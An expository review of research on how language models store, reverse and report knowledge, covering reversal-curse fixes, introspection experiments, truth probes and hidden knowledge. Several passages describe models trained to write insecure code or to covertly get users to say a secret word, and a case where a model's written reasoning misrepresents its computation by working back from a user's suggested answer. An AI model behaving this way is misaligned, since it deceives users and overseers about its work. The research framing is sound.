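Classification and comparison questions name a person, so a model can first write out the facts it has learned about that person and then use them to answer. It can't do this with a reversed question, because the name is the answer. Sometimes a model can get around this with intermediate steps. For example, GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing the given verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with the new number. This works because online Bibles print numbers both before and after verses, so the model has learned to link verses and numbers in both directions.

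Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for such routes. They first fine-tuned it on invented facts. Then they gave it examples of useful reasoning from another model and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. On syllogisms, which combine two learned facts, the reasoning model did about as well as a model given all the facts in its prompt. It also did well on reversals that it could work out from other facts.

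These gains carried over to a second set of facts that the model had learned but never practised reasoning about. Adding written-out consequences to the training data, as Lampinen and colleagues had done, did not help with the second set. The added text had evidently taught the model particular answers rather than the method it learned through practice.

Strict reversals, which can't be answered from any other fact, remained hard. On the celebrity data, ordinary fine-tuning failed even when the model had 16 attempts. Reasoning helped, but accuracy on a single attempt stayed low and well below that of the prompted model. In one successful case, the model had to name the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It listed the celebrities it could recall, including Cassidy Hammond, an architect, and Tessa Montgomery, a hoverboard racer, and checked each description against the question.

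This is the search that Bayes' rule requires, and it uses only forward links. It fails if the model never generates the right name or recalls a description incorrectly. The conditions were also favourable, because the dataset had only 120 names and the researchers had trained the model to produce them at random. The same search would hardly be practical with 100,000 biographies.

### Training the backward link

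The most direct fix is to supply text in the opposite order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on the same text backwards, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversals than standard models trained with the same amount of computation.

Another approach changes what the model predicts, training it to fill gaps in text where it can use the words on both sides. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that *GLM*, a model trained this way, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

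Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept both the usual word order and the usual training objective. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples, using three kinds of sentence:

- *The forward fact, repeated six times.* The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- *A roundabout identity.* The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
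- *A plain identity.* The name of Bob is Bob.

The identities contain no new information about who married whom. Yet when the researchers asked for Bob's wife, the model answered correctly about 50% of the time, compared with nearly 0% after training on forward facts alone.

Their proof for a one-layer network explains how a tautology can help. The idea is visible in a simplified case with one couple, where each number shows how strongly an input name suggests an output name:

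| | Input Alice | Input Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Output Alice | 1 | *x* |
| Output Bob | 1 | 1 |

The forward fact sets the lower-left number, and the identities set the two on the diagonal. No training sentence sets *x*, the backward link. But under the conditions of the proof, training favours the table with the smallest *nuclear norm*, the sum of its singular values, which measures how complex a table is. The norm is √5, or about 2.24, when *x* is 0, and falls to its minimum of 2 when *x* is 1. The simplest table that fits the data therefore includes the backward link. Without the identities, the diagonal can be 0, so the norm is 1 + |*x*|, which is smallest when *x* is 0.

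The proof also assumes that the network represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so it takes knowledge of the inverse relation for granted. The recipe was fragile in the real model. Replacing the roundabout identity with "The name of Alice is Alice" left the model unable to reverse anything. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers, but about 10% for three-token names. The model also tended to copy, answering that Bob's wife is Bob.

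Ma and colleagues say that they broke the reversal curse without training on reversed facts. No training sentence gives Alice as the answer to a question that names Bob, but "the wife of Alice's husband" refers to him indirectly, as "Alice's husband". If the network works out that this means Bob, the sentence trains it to get from Bob to Alice.

### One fact or two?

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked what changes inside a model when training enables it to reverse facts. They studied two methods that hide words during training. In one, the model fills gaps using the text on both sides, as BERT does. In the other, an ordinary next-word model reads a sentence with a gap, such as "___ directs the Karsay Observatory", then has to predict the complete sentence, "Obrecht directs the Karsay Observatory". They tested reversals of facts that had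 appeared in only one order, and repeated the training without ever hiding the first item, which is Obrecht in this example.

| Facts | Gap filling | Gapped copy, then full sentence | First item never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that the models learned to reverse facts only if training sometimes made them produce Obrecht from Karsay. Reading text on both sides of a gap was not enough. The methods therefore seem to teach a backward link rather than make the forward link reversible.

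The researchers then compared a model's activations just before it answered a question with those just before it answered the reversed question. The activations were far apart, and a linear probe found no consistent step from a fact to its reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models seem to store the two directions as separate entries. The distance alone is weak evidence for this, because a network about to write "Karsay" should differ from one about to write "Obrecht" even if both answers come from the same stored fact. A linear probe could also miss a more complex connection.

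Work on *masked diffusion models*, which write text by filling gaps in any order, supports the same conclusion. A model trained on "Power is Knowledge" learns to complete "___ is Knowledge". Jeon and colleagues show that in a one-layer version, the support for "Power" is the product of two numbers. One is how strongly "Knowledge" suggests "Power", regardless of where the words appear, and the other is how much the model attends to "Knowledge" when filling the gap. The first number also helps the model complete "Knowledge is ___", where the word order is reversed. But even in this model, a different number records how strongly "Power" suggests "Knowledge", and training must strengthen it separately.

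A model that passes a reversal test may therefore hold two entries that happen to agree, rather than one fact that it can use in either direction. In Davies's terms, the answers would have no common cause. Changing the fact in one direction and asking about it in the other would be a better test. Berglund and colleagues note that the editing method of Meng and colleagues, which made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, does not work in both directions. If Obrecht moved to another observatory, a model with two entries could learn where she now works and still name her as the director of Karsay. The same could happen with a false claim that researchers plant in a model.

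### Recent frontier models

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Some of the questions are reversed, meaning they ask for whatever the article mentions first. The study counted only facts that a model could reproduce when given the original passage. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning reduced the gap from 9 points to 2.

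In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the models, and nine models did better on the reversed version. The study interprets this as evidence that the models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. However, a multiple-choice question supplies the missing name. If the question asks which band first played at the Boardwalk club and "Oasis" is an option, the model can start from Oasis and use the forward link, as Gemini did with its list of celebrities.

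GPT-5's 74% also doesn't show that the model can reverse a fact it has read in only one order. Well-known facts appear online in many forms, so its training text probably contained many of these in both directions.

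## Knowledge that models use but do not state

In most of the experiments so far, a training text or a prompt stated a claim, and researchers tested what the model could do with it. A model can also learn something that no text states. It may act on this knowledge without reporting it, or give a false account of what it is doing.

### Facts that no training text states

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between well-known cities and a place they called "City 50337". One example put it 16,900 km from Sydney. The distances fitted Paris, but none of the training examples identified the city. It was one of five hidden cities, each with about 5,000 examples. The researchers left out known cities within 2,000 km of a hidden one, so that the model couldn't get the answer from a near neighbour. They then asked the model to name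 the city without a chain of thought. They call this ability *inductive out-of-context reasoning*, inductive because the model has to combine many examples and out-of-context because none of the examples is in the prompt.

The models named the right city 56% of the time. A model that had learned the five hidden cities but had to guess which number belonged to which would have scored 20%. The models could also use the city's identity to answer other questions. When asked what people eat in City 50337, they gave the right food an average probability of 57%, even when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

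The models' distance predictions were wrong by 283 km on average, which is more than the distance from Paris to Brussels, so some models may not have located the city precisely enough to name it. The other 44% of answers therefore can't be counted as knowledge that the models had but couldn't state.

Another task shows a clearer gap between using knowledge and stating it. Each model trained on pairs of numbers from two hidden functions, such as *x* − 1 and 3*x*, and learned to reproduce the mixture almost perfectly. It was poor at picking the two functions from a list, though better than the baseline. The training text contained no label like "City 50337" to which the model could attach what it had learned.

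A model's probabilities can also contain information that its answers do not. Researchers trained some models on flips of a coin that landed heads 70% of the time, and others on flips of a coin that landed heads 80% of the time. The models did not state their coin's bias very accurately. But the researchers could use the probability each model gave to the answer "0.8" to correctly identify its coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Distinguishing the two coins with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined many examples.

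Two of the results differ from those of the reversal experiments. Models that had learned to compute *f*(*x*) from *x* could also find *x* from *f*(*x*). Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models already knew how to invert simple functions, so they only had to work out which function it was. GPT-3.5 also did worse with the examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, whereas models reverse a fact more easily when it is in the prompt. No single example in this task contains the answer, so the model can't find it by matching words. The comparison was uneven, with at most 200 examples in the prompt and thousands in training, but increasing the number in the prompt from 10 to 200 had hardly helped.

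The researchers wanted to know whether developers can keep a dangerous fact from a model by deleting it from the training text, or whether the model can still infer it from the text that remains. They considered this ability too unreliable in the models of 2024 to be a practical threat, but GPT-4 was better at it than GPT-3.5.

### Describing a learned habit

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that a model can also describe a habit it learned only from examples. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats this and the hidden cities result as the same kind of inference. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used three of Betley's set-ups with open models. They trained models to prefer gambles to safe payments, to write code with security flaws, or to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get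 someone to say a secret word without saying it first itself. The training never described these habits. The table shows how often the models described them correctly after training that adjusted every layer and after a minimal adjustment to one layer.

| Habit | Example question | Every layer | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | Which do you prefer: risk or safety? | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 82% | 85% |
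| Eliciting the word "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% | 66% |
| Eliciting the word "spring" | The same | 68% | 56% |

Adding a single fixed vector to the activations worked about as well as the one-layer training. This suggests a modest explanation for the first row. A vector that pushes the model towards risk in every context could make it both choose the gamble and write "risk" when asked for its preference, even if the model represents nothing about its own habits. The answer would be true, but it would come from the same vector as the behaviour, not from the model observing that behaviour. This explanation works less well for some of the other questions, such as one that asked for a dictionary definition of the secret word.

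The ability was also specific to each habit. The vectors for risk and insecure code were nearly unrelated, and swapping them produced correct self-descriptions only 10% to 22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models may adopt separate personas for separate contexts rather than develop a general awareness of themselves.

### Explanations that do not match the computation

A model's description of how it reached an answer can also be wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked how it had correctly added 36 and 59, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the computation inside the model and found a different method. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, another determined that it ended in 5 because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9, and the combined result was 95.

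The researchers think the model probably learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its explanation imitates the ones people write, while its method of adding developed as training adjusted the weights. The explanation therefore describes a correct way to do the sum, but not the one the model used.

Tracing methods of this kind approximate the network and can miss pathways, so interventions are better evidence. The component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active when the model completed the year in a journal citation. The model can calculate that year from the volume number and the year the journal began. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

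Written reasoning can mislead in the same way. In one problem, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user said the answer was 4. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, which it can't calculate. The trace showed that it had divided the user's answer by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model wrote a different value for the cosine to match. In an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model did perform the calculation it wrote down, and a wrong suggestion did not change the result.

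### Stereotypes in association tests

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to study attitudes that people do not report. It measures how quickly people sort words when two categories share a key, for example "flower" and "pleasant". People who say they hold egalitarian views are often faster when the pairing fits a stereotype.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted the test for models. GPT-4 looked almost free of bias on standard benchmarks. When a question invited a stereotype but gave too little information to answer, it said so 98% of the time. In the association test, it had to write "girl" or "boy" beside each of 14 school subjects. It put "girl" beside five of the seven humanities and "boy" beside five of the seven sciences. The score adds the two shares and subtracts 1:

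5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a complete one. GPT-4 scored 1 in an example that paired "black" and "white" with pleasant and unpleasant words.

"Black" and "white" have many uses unrelated to people, so the highest scores are hard to interpret. The association was weaker but still present when the researchers used African or Arab names instead. To test decisions, they had GPT-4 write short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It tended to recommend the Black candidate for the secretarial post. Biases in decisions were generally weaker than those in word pairings.

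A model can produce these results without believing the stereotype. Any model trained on human writing will have learned that the stereotype exists, and when a task forces it to pair every word, it may choose the most familiar pairings. Psychologists have a similar disagreement about people's results. Some think the test measures hidden attitudes, while others think it reflects regularities in what people see and read.

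*Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, when asked to reconsider word pairings it had written, immediately pointed out the bias in them. It could have done this by reading its own answer, so the result doesn't show that it had any access to what produced the pairings.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave newer models the word test on 15 of the stereotypes, with and without reasoning.

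| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row compares different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. The Claude row is better evidence because it uses Opus 4.1 in both conditions. Reasoning did not produce a similar reduction for words such as "cause", which is neutral in meaning but often appears beside bad things. Reasoning therefore probably gives some models the chance to recognise a stereotype and avoid it, rather than weakening associations in general.

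### Injecting a concept

To check a self-report, researchers need to know what is happening inside the model, which is usually the hard part. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided the difficulty by putting a known state there himself. His method, *concept injection*, has three steps:

1. Record the model's activations after a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. The difference is a vector that represents the concept.
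2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Add the vector to the activations in one layer while the model answers. In control trials, add nothing.

With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. It gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. A success counted only if the model reported the injection before it wrote the concept's name, because otherwise it could have noticed the concept by reading its own words. In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything, but the concept still affected its wording, and it added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

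Injecting the same vectors did not increase wrong "yes" answers to unrelated questions, which suggests that injection does not simply make a model more likely to say yes. The explanation in the prompt did affect the results. When Lindsey left it out and asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept.

In another experiment, he inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation where it made no sense. The model called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that point, it tended to accept the word as intended. Its account of what it had meant to write therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on the text.

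#### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Noticing an injection and naming the concept seem to be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. At the best layer for each result, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers and named the concept in 13.9%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, although there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. If Qwen had partial access to the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to it.

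Some of the detections probably came from a tendency to agree with strange questions. Injection into many layers made the models as likely to say that *another* model had received a thought as to say that they had. Even at a layer and strength where this did not happen, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so a tendency to agree does not explain all of the detections.

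The later stages of training can make these reports more accurate but less frequent. Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), found that the version of Google's Gemma3-27B without assistant training reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The assistant version gave no false alarms but detected only 10.8% of injections at moderate strength. When the researchers removed the pattern of activations that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. They suggest that training taught the model to deny having thoughts, which suppressed true reports as well as false ones.

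Lederman and Mahowald found signs of the same suppression. When their models answered "no", the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as in control trials, but the last layers reversed this. Models can also encode a correct answer to a factual question but give a wrong one.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) found that adding a document explaining introspection to the prompt improved detection in a Qwen model but lowered Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

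### Telling a report from a guess

Anyone who learned addition at school could have predicted Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59. Even a true report is weak evidence that a model has information about itself if an outsider could have guessed the same thing. Researchers have used three main controls to rule out such guesses.

One way to test for introspection is to compare the model with an outsider. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines introspection as gaining knowledge that comes from internal states and not from training data. It found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that the first model might have done this by running the same computation it would use to act. It would then have an advantage over the outsider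 without having examined its own states.

Another control is to teach the model an arbitrary trait. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using random weights for different features, and the models then reported those weights accurately. The models couldn't have worked out the weights from general knowledge, just as they couldn't work out the identity of City 50337. But the reports may still have come from stored information about the models' habits rather than from monitoring a decision as it happened.

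The strongest control is to change the internal state while the text stays the same, as concept injection does, so that the model's report must depend on the state. Singh and colleagues argue that this still leaves open what the model detects, because "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They therefore added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, and four open models often mistook these for injections. They add that a simple rule that nobody would call introspection could also pass an injection test, by printing "altered" whenever the activations were unusually large.

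In some experiments, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. In one, the label described the balance between a fact the model knew and a contradictory claim in the prompt. Gemma 3-27B predicted it with 48% accuracy. In a re-examination of these experiments, a simple classifier that saw only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 57%. The model may therefore have predicted the label from the input, without access to its own states.

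*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) distinguishes an intervention that affects the answer directly from one that another part of the network reads and represents. It proposes making the intervention too small to have a measurable effect on the output. If the model still detects the intervention, it can't be doing so from damage to its own text. In a first test, two models detected interventions no better than chance.

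Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked models *where* an injection had occurred, which a general tendency to say yes can't answer. They injected a concept at one of ten words in a prompt, or nowhere, and scored only the first word of the reply. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, the results were:

| Model | Right position (chance 10%) | False alarms |
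|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 12% |

These rates overstate what the models can usually do, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. The false alarms also depended heavily on the labels. With shuffled digits, Llama reported an injection in 87% of the trials that had none. But accuracy was below chance with random vectors of the same size, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the results. Accuracy was also low when the prompt included the concept's name and nothing was injected.

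Zou and colleagues then traced the reports to a few *attention heads*, the parts of a network that move information between words. One group influenced whether a model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. When the researchers made these later heads attend to a different word, the models most often named that word's position, although the effect was weaker in Gemma.

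This is good evidence that the reports depend on the injected state and not on a guess from the text. Whether it is evidence of introspection depends on the definition. Zou and colleagues say a model introspects when it detects an internal change, if its report depends on that change and does not directly translate it into words. Singh and colleagues also require that the model represent its own state through a process that researchers can separate from the one that performs the task.

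## Reading what a model represents while it answers

A self-report depends on how well a model can describe its own states, so researchers often read the model's activations directly. One tool for this is a *truth probe*, which is trained to tell true sentences from false ones.

### Training a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained their probes in a typical way:

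1. They collected true and false sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and labelled each one 1 or 0.
2. They ran each sentence through the model and recorded one layer's activations at the final full stop, where the network can draw on the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. They subtracted the average list for the training sentences. What remains, *h*, is how this sentence differs from the average.
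4. They fitted a list of weights, *w*, so that the formula below gives values near 1 for true sentences and near 0 for false ones.
5. They tested the probe on sentences that they had not used to fit it.

p(true) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*w*·*h*))

*w*·*h* is the sum of the numbers in *h*, each multiplied by its weight. If *h* had two numbers instead of 4,096 and the weights were (2, −1), a sentence with *h* = (1.5, 0.5) would give 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so its probability of being true would be 0.92. A sentence with *h* = (−1, 0.5) would give −2.5 and a probability of 0.08. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a *truth direction*.

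The usual score for a probe is the *AUC*, the share of pairs of one true and one false sentence in which the probe gives the true sentence the higher value. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards scores 0.

A probe with thousands of weights can find some difference between almost any two sets of sentences. Testing it on new sentences about the same topic rules out memorisation, but the probe may still have learned something specific to that topic. After training on cities, it might only detect whether a city and a country often appear together. If the same weights also separate true from false sentences about animals or chemistry, the activations for true sentences must share something across topics, and that shared feature is more likely to be truth.

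Several groups reported such probes in 2022 and 2023. Collin Burns and colleagues found a truth direction without labels by looking for one that assigned opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks on labelled sentences from six topics. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that linear directions also worked on new topics and sentence structures.

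*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether the wording alone could explain Marks and Tegmark's results. Classifiers given only the words scored close to chance on most of the datasets, so the probes were picking up more than wording. But after training on sentences that say one number is larger than another, the probe for Llama-2-13B classified only 7% of "smaller than" sentences correctly, and the probe for Llama-2-70B classified 55%. The 13B probe made nearly the same mistakes as the wording classifier, which got 0%, presumably because two numbers that make a "larger than" sentence true make the matching "smaller than" sentence false.

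### New wordings and harder sentences

After a change of wording, a probe may still work at some layers but fail at others. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain sentences about cities and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers onward, the probes were almost perfect on plain sentences. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUC on negated sentences was close to 0, meaning they labeled true sentences false and false ones true. A probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together would produce this reversal, because Paris and France still belong together in the false sentence "Paris is not in France". In the middle layers, probes trained on the same plain sentences worked on both plain and negated ones.

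The probes also did worse when a sentence took more work to check. They were reliable for single facts and for two facts joined by "and". When the model had to do arithmetic or check a claim such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" against a list of five, the probes detected little until much later layers. They also transferred poorly to tasks with several steps. Truth probes are therefore least dependable for entailed claims, where the model has to work out whether the claim is true. A low score there may mean that the model never did so, not that the probe missed the result. Telling the model to judge whether each sentence was correct also changed the truth directions and could improve transfer between factual tasks.

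In these tests, the probe might fail only because the text differs from what it was trained on. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training a new probe on each altered set of sentences. The researchers added typing errors and stray punctuation, translated the sentences into French and Spanish, or gave them the word order of Yoda in *Star Wars*. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was at least 0.96 on the original simple sentences and fell as the sentences became less like ordinary text, measured by how improbable they were under the model. It fell about as fast on exam questions that the model had answered correctly as on the full set. The decline was fastest in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B.

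Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge depends on familiar phrasing. Part of the decline may instead have occurred because enough typing errors make a sentence unreadable and machine translation sometimes changes its meaning. Translation reduced the AUC sharply even though the models assigned the translated sentences no lower probability than the originals.

A probe that is not retrained can also fail after milder rewording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes an "honesty direction" in five models fine-tuned on wrong answers. The direction's AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions and 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases, including those that replaced only some of the words.

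### Truth or something correlated with it

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected early on that a probe may detect something that only correlates with truth. They showed that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated versions of their training sentences, which a probe that had learned to recognise truth should handle correctly. Many other properties would fit the training labels just as well, since true sentences also tend to be more familiar and more widely believed than false ones.

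In response to the finding about negation, Haller and colleagues trained probes on negated sentences and found that they separated true from false about as well for those sentences as for plain ones. They conclude that the earlier probes were at fault, not the models' representations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer depends more on the language model than on the probe. According to Poulis and colleagues, it found strong transfer to simple logical variants of a sentence but weaker transfer to general knowledge questions. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues separated two directions, one that reverses when a sentence contains "not" and one that doesn't. Poulis and colleagues found that the reversing direction dominates in early layers, that the two are about equally strong at layer 12, which Bürger's group had studied, and that the non-reversing direction dominates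 in later layers.

These replies show that some probes still work on negated sentences, but not that the probes detect truth. A probe that detected whether most people would agree with a sentence would also pass this test, because people who agree that Paris is in France disagree that it is not. To tell truth from popular agreement, an experimenter needs sentences on which the two differ, such as popular misconceptions that the model has learned to reject, or false claims planted through training.

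A model's activations may not show whether its *own answer* is correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that a model itself decides whether to refuse a question or make up an answer, so something in its activations must produce that decision. But whether the answer is correct also depends on facts about the world that the model need not represent. In the study's tests, using activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over predictions from the question alone. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) similarly argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true, since a model can recall a strong association and still be wrong.

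### Hidden factual knowledge

If activations do contain information about which answers are correct, a model might know facts that it fails to state. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave this idea a precise definition. They take a question, collect plausible answers, and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. The model's knowledge of the fact, *K*, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

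*K* = pairs ranked correctly ÷ all pairs

The score can come from the model's output or from its internal states. One output score is the probability that the model generates the answer, and another is the probability that it outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the activations. The model has *hidden knowledge* if the internal score gives a clearly higher *K* than any output score does.

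One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
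| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. In the first column of scores, "Volvo" scores higher than three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so *K* is 3/8. In the second, "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", and a tie does not count as a correct ranking. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. It also gives every answer a probability below 0.5 of being right, so a researcher who looked only for scores above 0.5 would conclude that Gemma did not know the answer.

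Gekhman and colleagues asked three models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. On average, *K* was 40% higher with the probe than with the best output score, a relative difference like that between 0.50 and 0.70. The difference ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had trained the probe on correct answers that were the model's first choice and on wrong answers sampled more randomly. Such training could teach a probe to favour answers the model is likely to give, but this bias would not help the probe with answers the model almost never gives.

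Recovering this knowledge is difficult. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the correct answer.

### How much is really hidden?

Some knowledge that seems hidden is already visible in the output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96 on forms of argument that it had not seen in training.

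Before each answer, the model also gives "yes" and "no" a score. "Yes" usually led "no" by more when the conclusion was valid, and ranking the conclusions by this lead gave an AUC of 0.89. The model always answered "yes" because "yes" scored higher even for invalid conclusions. Requiring a larger lead before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the lead's. Macaw, which answered "yes" too readily in the closure tests, may also have ranked the sentences better than its answers showed.

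Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is of this kind. But a badly placed cut-off cannot explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because *K* depends only on how the answers rank. Villuri and colleagues also found that, in ordinary question answering, a classifier using ten features of the visible answer text did at least as well as probes on the activations. This objection is harder to answer, because Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with scores based on the model's probabilities, which leaves open how much a classifier could learn from the text of the answers.

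A probe may also succeed because some questions are hard for every model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests this by predicting a model's correctness from the activations of other models. The model's own activations had an advantage only on factual questions where the models disagreed, and it was about 5%. They had no advantage in mathematics. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) likewise reports small gains from adding activations to information from the output. The AUC rose by 0.03 for Qwen and 0.06 for Llama on multiple-choice questions, and by 0.004 or less on a task where the output already predicted nearly all the errors.

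The evidence suggests that language models have some hidden factual knowledge, at least those with 7 to 9 billion parameters. How much is uncertain, because the advantage of reading a model's internal representations over its output tends to shrink as researchers make better use of the output.

### Stable answers and unstable activations

The paraphrase tests don't show whether a model that answers correctly in every wording also represents the fact the same way each time. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in 16 open models in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* They asked the models for 4,411 facts and mathematical results, first in an original wording and then with changes to the phrasing, format, surrounding text or language. Each time, they recorded the activations just before the model began to answer.

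Asking in another language shifts the activations for all questions in a similar way. The researchers estimated each shared shift from other questions and removed it, which accounted for at least 93% of the squared change. They then divided the remaining change by the typical distance between two different facts of the same kind, such as the countries in which two towns lie. Averaged over the later layers, the result is the fact's *drift*, from which they calculated its *latent state stability*:

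stability = 1 ÷ (1 + drift)

A fact has a stability of 1 if its activations do not move, and 0.5 if they move as far as the typical distance to another fact.

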